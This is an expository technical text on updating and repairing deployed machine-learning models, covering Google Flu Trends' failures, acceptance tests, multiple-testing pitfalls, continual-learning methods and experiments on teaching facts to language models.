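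In one trial, a small model sorted 2,999 customer requests into 30 categories and got 84.9% right. An agent found that the 453 failures had a few main causes. For example, the model labeled 39 of the 40 flight status questions it got wrong as "time", probably because many of them began with "how long". The agent built a dataset of 1,254 examples, and the retrained model corrected 450 of the 453 failures and kept 197 of 198 answers that had been right. When the agent added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors, the score on the failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version. The whole run cost about $3.50.

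Atreja and colleagues report an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the accuracy on all requests and the second is the share of old failures that the new model corrected. The training data included corrected versions of those failures, so the 99.3% is not evidence of accuracy on new requests.

The tests on held-out questions are more informative. They used seven tasks with artificially damaged logs, in which a rising share of the examples would teach the wrong answer. For example, in one mathematics problem someone "didn't buy" an item, but the recorded answer was calculated as if they had. On school mathematics problems, the agent raised a model's accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2% over three rounds, while the accuracy of a baseline that retrained on every logged example fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. However, the baseline also received many wrong corrections and sometimes trained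 on its own errors. In a second test on mathematics problems, every method received correct answers.

| Training data | All questions | Damaged questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| All logs, 40% of them harmful | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Logs plus random clean examples | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
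| Pioneer Agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

The agent beat clean examples alone by one percentage point on 572 questions, which is well within the range of chance. Most of the gain therefore came from leaving out harmful examples, which a team with a clean dataset could achieve without an agent.

### Updating on one correction at a time

Some operators cannot wait for the next retraining. For example, when a bank's support system misclassifies a new type of request, staff may correct it on the spot. *OCRR* (Grassi, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well classifiers learn from such corrections, one after another. In one test on banking questions, the classifier first learns 67 of 77 categories. It then receives a stream of questions from the other ten, and after each mistake it gets the right label and makes one update. The table shows the final accuracy on both sets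 of categories.

| Method | New categories | Original categories |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 95.2% |
| Small training step on a linear classifier | 54.4% | 92.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 40.5% | 94.6% |
| Online logistic regression from a standard library | 86.7% | 0% |
| Small training step on adapters in a large language network | 77.1% | 10.8% |
| Stored examples, no limit | 88.7% | 95.4% |
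| Stored examples, random sample of 1,000 | 80.7% | 89.7% |
| Stored examples, latest 100 only | 98.8% | 1.4% |

In Grassi's own stored-example method, a frozen network turns each question into an embedding, which the program stores with the question's label. To classify a new question, the program finds the five most similar stored questions, drops any much less similar than the closest one, and takes a majority vote of the remaining labels. A correction adds one entry and changes no parameters. Unlike the hot-day offsets, each entry also helps classify similar questions that the system has not yet seen.

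Each training step changes parameters that all the categories share. Because the stream contains only new categories, every step pushes the model towards them, and with adapters in every layer of a large network, performance on the old categories soon drops. The adapters scored only 67.5% on the original categories before the first correction, so this baseline was already weak. Grassi also points out that larger batches, or old examples mixed into the updates, might have protected the baseline better.

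When staff corrected only one mistake in ten, the method that stored examples still scored 65.5% on the new categories, and online logistic regression was the only other method that recognised any of them. Storing a correction takes about 10 microseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for a training step on the adapters.

The benchmark assumes that every correction is right. A wrong label would stay in the store and could mislead the classifier on similar questions. The benchmark also tests only new categories, and a concept shift would be harder for this method. If the bank moved a familiar type of question to a different category, the old entries would usually outvote the first corrections until at least three of the five nearest neighbours had the new label or someone deleted the old entries.

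## Why repairs overfit and how to test them

Engineers fit a repair to the errors that prompted it, and those errors are always partly due to chance. A repair overfits when it reproduces chance patterns that will not recur. It then performs well on the data used to make it and badly on new data, so a team that tests it only on old failures will not notice the problem. Google Flu Trends is a well-known example. Google updated the model after a large failure, and it later failed in the opposite direction.

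### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the current figure from searches. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe how it worked. The engineers compared the weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches with flu figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The model then pooled those searches into one number and used a single equation:

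logit(share of doctor visits) = a + b × logit(share of searches)

On data from 2007 and 2008, which the engineers had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 or swine flu, began to spread. At the peak of its first wave, the CDC's figure was 2.7% and the model's estimate was 1.5%. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a review by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of 0.29 between the two for that wave. Searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of these searches than the number of flu cases would have suggested. The model had also been trained only on winter outbreaks, and this one began in spring.

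Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new version used about 160 terms, most containing the word "flu", and its training data included the first wave. Its correlation of 0.945 on that wave therefore shows only that it could fit data it had already seen. The second wave is better evidence, because only its first six weeks or so were in the training data. The new model's typical error on that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one, so the update worked in the short run.

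After an update, Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, compared with the CDC's figure of 6.1%. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's published estimates with a rule that uses no search data and predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From the first update onward, the average error was 0.38 percentage points for Google's model and 0.19 for the rule. That comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures the CDC first released, the average errors over the whole life of the service were 0.42 for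 Google's model and 0.27 for the rule.

### Complexity, search-engine changes or failure to adapt

Katsikopoulos and colleagues blame complexity. They argue that Google responded to a failure of Flu Trends by making the model bigger, and that the bigger model was fitted too closely to the past. Cook and colleagues describe the 2009 change as a "planned annual update", although the engineers did train the updated model on data from the new outbreak and allow less common searches. The number of search terms is also a poor measure of complexity because the model pooled its terms, so going from 45 to 160 did not add 115 fitted weights. Both versions also lost accuracy in live use. Olson and colleagues found that the share of week-to-week variation that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the first version and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the second.

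The number of candidates searched is a stronger reason to suspect overfitting. Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that a team can start with a huge number of candidates if it selects strictly enough. With 10,000 useless candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, only one survives on average. At the same level, 50 million useless ones would leave 5,000.

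Even a strict significance test can't exclude every misleading term. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. A term like that passes any significance test on winter outbreaks but is useless for predicting a summer one. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) note in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that cutting 50 million terms to 45 did not prevent the failure, and that a test on held-out data from the same population is much easier to pass than one on a population that has changed.

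Another explanation is that Google changed its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that results would suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that they would show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could increase flu-related searches without an increase in flu. The dates fit, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Heavy news coverage of flu is a less complete explanation, because it comes and goes while the overestimates lasted two years. Nobody outside Google could test either explanation properly, because the company never published the full list of search terms the model used.

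Castle thinks the model failed because it could not adapt. Repeating last week's figure, like adding the latest residual to a forecast, removes the bias after a lasting shift but adds noise. Suppose hot-day demand varies around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 2 GW, and that level rises by 3 GW. The old model's expected squared error is then 13 GW², compared with 8 GW² for repeating the last hot day's demand and 4 GW² for a model with the correct new level. Castle adds that repeating the last figure fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially, so the rule is a useful benchmark but often a poor way to forecast.

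Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, used only the data available at each date to assess when Google should have refitted the model. Their method compares keeping, recalibrating and refitting the model, and allows for how much the user dislikes uncertainty. In 2008 almost every setting favoured keeping the model. In 2009 the settings were evenly split between recalibrating and refitting, and by 2011 nearly all favoured refitting. These dates are approximate because they had to guess the costs and analysed estimates for only one region around New York.

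The last two explanations are compatible. Changes in how people searched, whatever their cause, made the old relation wrong, and it stayed wrong for two years because the weights were fixed. The evidence is weakest for the explanation that 160 terms were too many.

### ARGO

A model that learns from each new CDC report can test this reading. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built one that refits every week on the previous two years of data. Its inputs are past CDC figures, including those from half a year and a year earlier, and 100 search terms. Each term has its own weight, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero. On average, the model kept 14 terms a week.

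The table gives each method's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error from repeating last week's figure, so a method with a value above 1 did worse than that simple rule. The search-only method also refits its weights on a two-year window but does not use past flu figures as inputs.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | Search terms only, refitted | Last three CDC figures only | ARGO |
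|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 season | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 season | 3.28 | 2.21 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 season | 5.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 1.83 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Refitting alone was not enough. The search-only method did no better than the simple rule over the whole period, and in 2011–12 its error was more than twice as large. Search data still helped, since ARGO clearly beat the model that used only CDC figures. Google's later updates also helped. In its last two seasons, Flu Trends did slightly better than repeating last week's figure.

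ARGO corrects itself by changing how much weight it gives each input. When swine flu appeared, data from past seasons made its estimate too low, and a week later the refitted model relied more on searches. In the 2012–13 season, an unprecedented surge of searches caused all the search-based methods to get the timing of the peak wrong. ARGO was off by one week and Google Flu Trends by about four.

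Yang and colleagues made ARGO's estimates afterwards, when they already knew how Google's model had failed, and a design chosen with that knowledge can itself overfit. However, they based each estimate only on earlier data, and the results barely changed when they used the CDC's unrevised reports. They warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would still cause errors until ARGO had relearned its weights.

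### The worst of many groups

Google's engineers searched millions of terms, but a much smaller search can also mislead. Suppose the grid company's engineers sort 80 recent days into 20 groups of four, by weekday, wind and other conditions, and look for the group with the worst bias. If the forecaster has no bias in any group and its residuals have a standard deviation of 2 GW, the average of four residuals has a standard deviation of 1 GW. The largest of the 20 averages will typically be about 1.9 GW, which looks like a systematic failure.

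If the engineers add that average to the group's forecasts, the mean squared error on the four days used to calculate it falls from about 6.8 to 3.0, so the correction appears to work. On new days, the error rises from 4 to about 7.8. An offset estimated from four days in a group chosen beforehand would raise it only to 5, so most of the increase comes from choosing the worst group.

The simplest remedy is to find the group with one set of days and estimate its bias with another. In this example, the second estimate would centre on zero. The engineers could also demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of groups. With 20 groups of four days, a group's average would have to exceed 3.0 GW. But a group with a real bias of 3 GW would pass that test only about half the time. With eight days in each group, the threshold falls to 2.1 GW and the same group would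 pass 89% of the time.

Any method that searches for error slices faces this problem, because it examines far more than 20 groups. The same kind of noise explains why recalibrating on 100 patients made some risk models worse.

### Repeated updates and reused test data

Testing many updates has the same effect as searching many groups. If a team tests 20 useless updates at the 5% level, each on separate data, one passes on average. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

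Slightly harmful updates can also pass, and the harm accumulates. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one, so quality can fall a little at every step. If a team compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, a rule that allows a loss of one percentage point per update could in principle allow a loss of ten points over ten updates. The team can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference.

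The question became practical when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 to let makers of medical software change their algorithms after approval, under a plan agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated such updates and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies with no guaranteed error rate. Its two proposed policies kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful changes. They combine three older ideas:

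- Alpha-investing gives the developer a budget of error probability. Each test spends part of it, and each success earns some back.
- Group-sequential tests examine the data at planned stages, with thresholds that allow for the repeated looks.
- Gate-keeping tests the requirements in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails.

If the first test has a significance level of 2.5% and each later test has half the level of the one before, the chance of approving any useless update stays below 5%, however many updates are tested. However, later updates need very strong evidence to pass. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that online tests of this kind control the error rate only if the data keep the same distribution throughout, and a team usually updates a model because the distribution has changed.

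These calculations assume that every test uses new data. Teams often reuse one held-out set, which gradually fits the model to that set even if they test honestly. For example, a team might test 20 versions of an image classifier on the same 100 held-out images. Each version changes 10 of the original's verdicts and is as likely to break a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one, so none is better than the original. The best of the 20 will still score nearly six points higher on those images, but the gain will vanish on new ones. If the team builds the next 20 versions on the winner, the held-out score will rise again.

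The safest remedy is to use a new held-out set for every decision. If labels are too expensive for that, the team can keep two sets, one for choosing between versions and one only for a final check. It can also limit the number of comparisons, or accept a new version only when its gain is larger than the best gain expected by chance from the same number of useless attempts.

### A forgery detector that repaired itself

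In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) recorded what happens when a system makes many such repairs without people. The system detects forged medical scans, such as those in which an image editor has added or removed a tumour. The researchers froze the detector's weights and let it change only the written reminders it receives with each image and a set of small image-analysis programs, many of which it wrote itself.

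A run had 20 rounds. In each, the detector classified 40 new labelled images, examined its errors and proposed changes. A change could not reduce the number of correct answers on those 40 images, or lose more than one correct answer on 100 validation images that stayed the same in every round. Chen and Feng tried 49 versions of the procedure.

The second check could stop only large mistakes. A useless change that alters ten verdicts at random passes about 62% of the time. A change that breaks six verdicts for every four it fixes loses two points on average but still passes 37% of the time.

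The gains typically grew for 4 to 10 rounds and then declined. Chen and Feng attribute the decline to a shortage of new kinds of error to learn from, after which proposals repeated earlier ones or added noise. In one run, the detector proposed the same reminder in eight consecutive versions of its instructions. Across 18 versions of the procedure, final accuracy was 3.0 points below the best round's. Part of that gap comes from picking the best of 20 scores, since scores that vary at random also tend to end below their peak. But 14 of the 18 versions peaked within the first ten rounds, while random variation would put only about half of the peaks there.

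The worst failure came from combining changes that were safe individually. In round 10 of one run, the system admitted three reminders, a rewritten instruction, and three new, modified or reactivated programs, each of which had passed both checks. Together, these seven changes made the detector far more likely to classify a scan as genuine. The share of forgeries it caught fell from 99% at the start to between 53% and 72%, and did not recover in the remaining ten rounds. Because the detector also rejected fewer genuine scans, a team that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement, from 79.5% for the unmodified detector to 83.0% at the end.

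The electricity example shows how changes that are safe alone can do harm together. Suppose one engineer adds 3 GW to hot-day forecasts, and another adds an air-conditioning term that also contributes 3 GW on hot days. Each change alone removes the bias and lowers the squared error from 13 to 4. With both, the forecasts are on average 3 GW too high and the error is 13 again. To catch this, Chen and Feng tested each batch of accepted changes as a whole and rejected it if the detector became much worse at recognising either genuine or forged scans.

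Chance also determined which version looked best. The best single run reached 87.0%, but two repetitions with different learning images reached 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs average 79.3%, no better than the unmodified detector. Another version, which merged proposals from three separate reviews of the errors, scored 86.5% and then 81.5% when repeated. Chen and Feng count its 84.0% average as a real gain. But the first run had already stood out among many, so the repetition alone is a fairer estimate. Its 81.5% is only two points above the unmodified detector on a 200-image test.

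The system from that first run did hold up on 2,000 new images, where accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9%, but whether another run would produce an equally good system is uncertain. The share of forgeries that the detector caught also fell from about 99% to 86%. None of the 49 versions simply shifted the detector's threshold for calling a scan forged, which might have achieved part of the same tradeoff.

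### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test decides whether a repaired model may replace the one in use. The forgery detector's test was once disabled by accident, when a programming error made every comparison end in a tie. Every proposed repair then passed, and nobody noticed for a day. Without the test, the version of the procedure that had reached 87.0% finished at 69.5%. Chen and Feng put the value of the test at the difference, 17.5 points. The difference is closer to 10 points when measured against that version's average over three runs. The system also finished about 10 points below a detector that had never changed.

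The strongest test uses data that arrive after the team has finished the repair. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to digital twins, which are models that follow a physical machine and help to control it. When the monitor detects a change, the program collects 100 new observations and trains an idle copy of the model on them. It then collects 30 more, runs both the live model and the copy on them, and computes the difference in loss for each case. Because neighbouring errors are similar, it estimates the uncertainty by resampling runs of three consecutive differences instead of single ones. The copy replaces the live model only if its loss is lower at the 5% significance level.

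This protection takes time. In a simulation, the system changed at step 200, the monitor raised an alarm at step 207 and the new model took over at step 356. The live model predicted poorly for most of that interval. In the electricity example, an exactly correct 3 GW offset lowers the squared error on hot days by an average of 9, but the daily improvement has a standard deviation of 12. The engineers would need about 11 new hot days for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the 5% significance level. If a summer has only two hot days, they must wait years or accept weaker evidence.

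Fresh data come mostly from current conditions, so the engineers also need to test the update on old ones. Adding 3 GW to every forecast would pass a test on hot days but make the forecasts much worse for the rest of the year. A useful rule is that an update may not make forecasts for any important regime worse by more than a set margin. Checking many regimes causes false alarms. If the engineers test ten regimes at the 5% level, a harmless update fails at least one test about 40% of the time, so a single failure is better treated as a reason to collect more data for that regime. Chen and colleagues' method for digital twins assumes that past conditions do not return and does not include a test on them.

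Comparing a repaired model with the old one can also set too low a standard. In late 2009 the updated Google Flu Trends was clearly better than the version it replaced. But its error was 26% larger than that of repeating last week's figure in the 2010–11 season, and more than three times as large the season after. A team that had used this simple rule as a baseline would have had a warning about a year before the long run of overestimates began.

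The flu case also shows that a model can pass an acceptance test and still fail later. If Google had run the two versions side by side in autumn 2009, the new one would have predicted better, and choosing it would have been right. It failed two years later, when conditions had changed. It is therefore useful to keep running the old model or a simple baseline beside the new one after the replacement, for as long as there are new outcomes to compare them against.

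If the new version fails, the team can restore the old one, provided it has kept a complete copy of the model, its data and its settings. Automatic rollback can do harm when its trigger is noisy. In the forgery study, one version of the procedure returned to its best earlier state whenever accuracy fell by more than three points. It finished at 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.0% without the rollback. Chen and Feng say the rule discarded useful learning, but the 87.0% figure is unstable, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Another version limited how many changes the system could make. An early harmful reminder got through, the limit then blocked changes that might have repaired it, and accuracy ended at 63.0%. Restoring an old version also helps only if it still fits current conditions. Google's first flu model had missed a pandemic, so returning to it in 2012 would not clearly have been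 an improvement.

Repeated failure is evidence that more updating will not help, because the cause may be a broken sensor or a missing input. The digital-twin system trains the copy further on new data when it fails the test, and after three failures in a row it can stop and ask for a person. This limit also makes it less likely that a useless update passes by chance. Each attempt gives a useless update another 5% chance of passing, so three attempts give it a 14% chance, and an unlimited number would eventually let one through.

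The test also needs to be checked. After the programming error, Chen and Feng began checking that the unmodified system could reproduce at least 70% of the answers it had just got right. When that check fails, their system ignores the test and admits any change whose program runs without crashing, then relies on later usage records to remove bad changes. For a medical detector, it would be more cautious to admit no changes until someone has repaired the test.

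## Learning the correction without losing earlier skills

An acceptance test can reject an update that damages forecasts in other regimes, but engineers still need an update that passes. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of new data while preserving its earlier skills. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of those skills during training, which can happen even when the model has enough parameters to handle both the old and new conditions.

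### How fixing one regime damages another

Suppose the electricity forecaster was accurate in all weather until households bought air conditioners, which raised demand by 3 GW on days above 33 °C. The engineers can adjust two parameters, a and b. The model adds a to every forecast, and on hot days it also adds b. Both start at 0, and the correct new values are a = 0 and b = 3.

The engineers retrain on recent hot days only. With a noise variance of 4 GW², the mean squared error on those days is

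(3 − a − b)² + 4

Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. The slope is the same for a and b, because raising either by 1 GW raises a hot-day forecast by 1 GW. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves both from 0 to 0.6. The hot-day error falls from 13 to 7.24, while the ordinary-day error, a² + 4, rises from 4 to 4.36.

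Training ends at a = b = 1.5. Hot-day forecasts are now right on average, but ordinary-day forecasts average 1.5 GW too high, and their error is 6.25. In a hundred-day summer with twenty hot days, the average error is 5.8 both before and after the repair.

Setting a = 0 and b = 3 would have fixed the hot days without harming other predictions. The hot-day data fit both solutions equally well, so nothing in them favored the harmless one. Large networks have the same problem with millions of shared parameters. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) explains that a network encodes earlier knowledge in the combination of its parameters, so changing them to fit new data can alter that knowledge.

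Researchers often measure the loss of earlier skills by backward transfer. For each earlier task, they subtract the model's accuracy right after learning it from its accuracy at the end of the task sequence, then average the differences. A model that never learns anything new has a backward transfer of about zero, so the figure means little without the average accuracy on all tasks.

### Replaying stored data

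The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into each update. If the engineers add ordinary days to the training data, any rise in a creates errors on them, and training ends near a = 0 and b = 3. With n stored ordinary days, a fits their average noise, which raises the ordinary-day error by 4/n. Even four stored days reduce the error to 5, compared with 6.25 without replay, and a hundred reduce it to 4.04.

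Replay takes storage and extra training time, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the data. The team also has to choose which examples to keep. One method tested in *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound images, limits how much of the stored data can come from the most common classes.

Stored data can also be out of date. Hot days from before the air-conditioner purchases would pull b back towards 0. Systems that learn by trial and error have a related problem. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that stored experience comes from earlier versions of the agent's behaviour, so it is poorly suited to algorithms that need data from the current version.

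ReCL, a method by Janetzky and colleagues, replays old data without storing it by reconstructing approximate versions from the network's weights. After long training, the weights of some networks approximately equal a weighted sum of the network's gradients at its training examples. ReCL starts from random images and adjusts them until a weighted sum of their gradients approximately matches the weights, then trains on these images along with the new data. The theory covers only certain networks, such as those without bias terms. The reconstruction technique comes from research on attacks that extract private training data, so ReCL may not satisfy a rule against keeping old records.

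### Penalising changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the update. It makes changes to a parameter costly if the old predictions depended on it. The training program minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- L_new is the loss on the new data.
- θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on the old data.
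- Fᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities that the model gave to the old outcomes depend on that parameter. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood.
- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

In the electricity example, with a noise variance of 4, a parameter's Fisher information F is 1/4 times the fraction of old days whose forecasts it affects. The parameter a affects every forecast, so its F is 0.25. If 2% of the old days were hot, F for b is 0.005, and the penalty for moving a is 50 times the penalty for moving b by the same amount. If L_new is the average negative log-likelihood on hot days, training with λ = 1 ends at a = 0.06 and b = 2.88, close to the ideal repair. With λ = 100 it ends at a = 0.02 and b = 0.99, which leaves a hot-day bias of 2 GW.

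Choosing λ is therefore a compromise between keeping old skills and learning new ones. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a stronger penalty seemed to make new tasks harder to learn, and that other researchers had the same trouble. The standard method also stores the Fisher information and the old parameter values for each task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks.

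The EWC penalty describes the old task only near the old parameter values. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) compared warning signals for forgetting, including the penalty and a more detailed stored summary of the old task. When the weights moved far within a few steps, the summary went out of date. The penalty depends only on how far the weights have moved, so it was a better signal than the summary on two of three image datasets and tied with it on the other. Retesting the model on old data was the best signal, or tied for best, in every such case. A team that cannot train on old data would still benefit from keeping a few old cases for testing.

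Learning without forgetting, a related method, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its parameters. It compares the new model's predictions on the new data with those of a frozen copy of the old model. This would not help in the electricity example, because the new data contain only hot days, for which the old predictions are wrong. The penalty would weaken the correction and still split it equally between a and b.

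### Changing only what old outputs do not depend on

Projection methods restrict the direction of each update. An ordinary forecast changes only when a changes, so the protected direction is (1, 0). The hot-day data push the parameters along (1, 1). Removing the protected part leaves (0, 1), and training changes only b. In a large network, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that the old tasks use, the program replaces the gradient g with

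g − UUᵀg

This requires storing U, and each new task adds directions to it. If the engineers also protected the old hot-day forecasts, they would add (1, 1) to the protected set, leaving no direction in which the model could learn. Projection protects old outputs whether or not they are still correct, so the engineers have to decide which outputs to keep.

Another option is to leave the shared parameters unchanged and store the correction separately, for example in an adapter, a corrector or a set of examples. The old behaviour can then be fully recovered, but the stored corrections take up more memory as they accumulate, and a program has to decide when each one applies. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested this with a language model that makes forecasts by following written guidance. Guidance developed on 2024 data still worked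 for commodities and exchange rates in 2025–26 but failed on search trends after their pattern changed. Revised guidance fixed the search forecasts but made the others slightly worse. Using the revised guidance only for search trends and the original for everything else gave the best overall result.

### Maintenance and electricity use in factories

Continual learning suits factories because old products stay in production while new ones arrive. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this at Bosch using five years of maintenance data on 25 product configurations. A model that learns a new configuration must still predict failures for the earlier ones. The machines generate so much data that storing all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible.

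The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which chooses actions that still work reasonably well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. The baselines included training further on each new configuration, online learning, methods for adapting a model to new conditions, and a separate model for each configuration. Compared with these, continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

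That is strong evidence that forgetting is expensive in practice and that existing methods reduce it. But the 40% is the gain over those baselines, and it does not show how close the method came to a model retrained on all five years of data. The gain also depends on how predictions affect costs through maintenance decisions, so prediction errors did not necessarily fall by 40%.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), another Bosch study, applied ReCL to data from a high-volume precision-machining process and to streaming machine data. ReCL improved performance on both, as well as on public image datasets and a public industrial dataset.

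Penalties alone can also help. *Continual Learning for very Short-Term Load Forecasting*, a project report from HKHLR, a high-performance computing centre in Hesse, Germany, covers 260 experiments on forecasting the electricity use of an industrial parts-cleaning process. When predictions worsened, a monitor triggered an update that penalized changes to what the model had learned. Models updated this way were consistently more accurate over time than a model that never changed, and more stable than one retrained on new data alone. The researchers introduced the data changes by hand and did not test replay.

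### Writing twenty facts into a language model

Language models are a harder test, because one set of weights holds knowledge about thousands of subjects. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a small adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before teaching the next.

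Researchers compared two kinds of data for training a model on a sequence of facts. One repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the model had trained on the twentieth fact, they asked it new questions about the previous 19. It answered 1% correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. With another set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

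O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to match the answers of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. Distillation gave 13% when the copy wrote the training answers and 27% to 31% when the model being trained wrote them.

Forgetting depended mainly on how the later facts were taught. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the training data for both the first fact and the later ten. The table shows the final accuracy on the first fact.

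| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The likely cause is that repetition damages what the model already knows. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, so the benefit of variety may come partly from smaller updates.

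They also tested a projection-style method that pushes each new adapter towards directions that earlier ones had not used. It reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not clearly improve accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts (46.7% with the method, 44.4% without it). The overlap was already close to zero, so this kind of interference probably explains little of the forgetting.

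Learning a fact raised the probability that the model assigned to a statement of it. Among facts taught by repetition that the model could no longer use in any answer, a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts may therefore have blocked access to the older ones without erasing them, although the researchers did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

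The updates also damaged unrelated abilities. On 100 general questions covering school mathematics, broad knowledge and following format instructions, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after updates on 20 facts, even with varied examples. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The edited model also became worse at using facts supplied in its prompt, which is the main alternative to updating the weights. When the prompt supplied invented facts that the model had never trained on, its accuracy on questions about them fell from 83.3% to 73.9%.

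Most of the facts in the experiment contradict what the model had already learned, which makes it a hard test in one respect. Facts that fit what it had learned may do less damage.

### A model that learns every night from its users

The fact-learning experiment supplied correct training data, but a deployed assistant often has none and must learn from its own work and its users' reactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated deployments of up to a year with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The model attempted 30 tasks each day, and each night a program trained an adapter on the attempts that some judge had accepted, along with lessons from the recent past.

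In the main test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model bought products in a simulated online shop, starting with a score of 13 out of 100. When the true outcome determined which attempts it was trained on, the score reached about 62 within a week, and the one run that lasted a year ended at 61. When the model judged its own attempts after receiving the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

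Between 17% and 47% of the lessons the models chose for themselves were failed attempts. Protecting the parameters did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including one that froze old adapters and added a new one every two days. All four scored 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14. Such designs can preserve a skill but do not stop the model from learning a bad habit.

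Kongsilp then trained a separate, frozen model to read users' reactions. One version misclassified polite thanks after a failure as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version accepted a reaction only if it contained a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned requests as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes.

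Those four runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. The cause is unknown. Too few lessons is a plausible explanation, since these runs received about two a day while the runs with true outcomes received about 20. But some other runs kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. A run with true outcomes and only two lessons a day would help settle the question.

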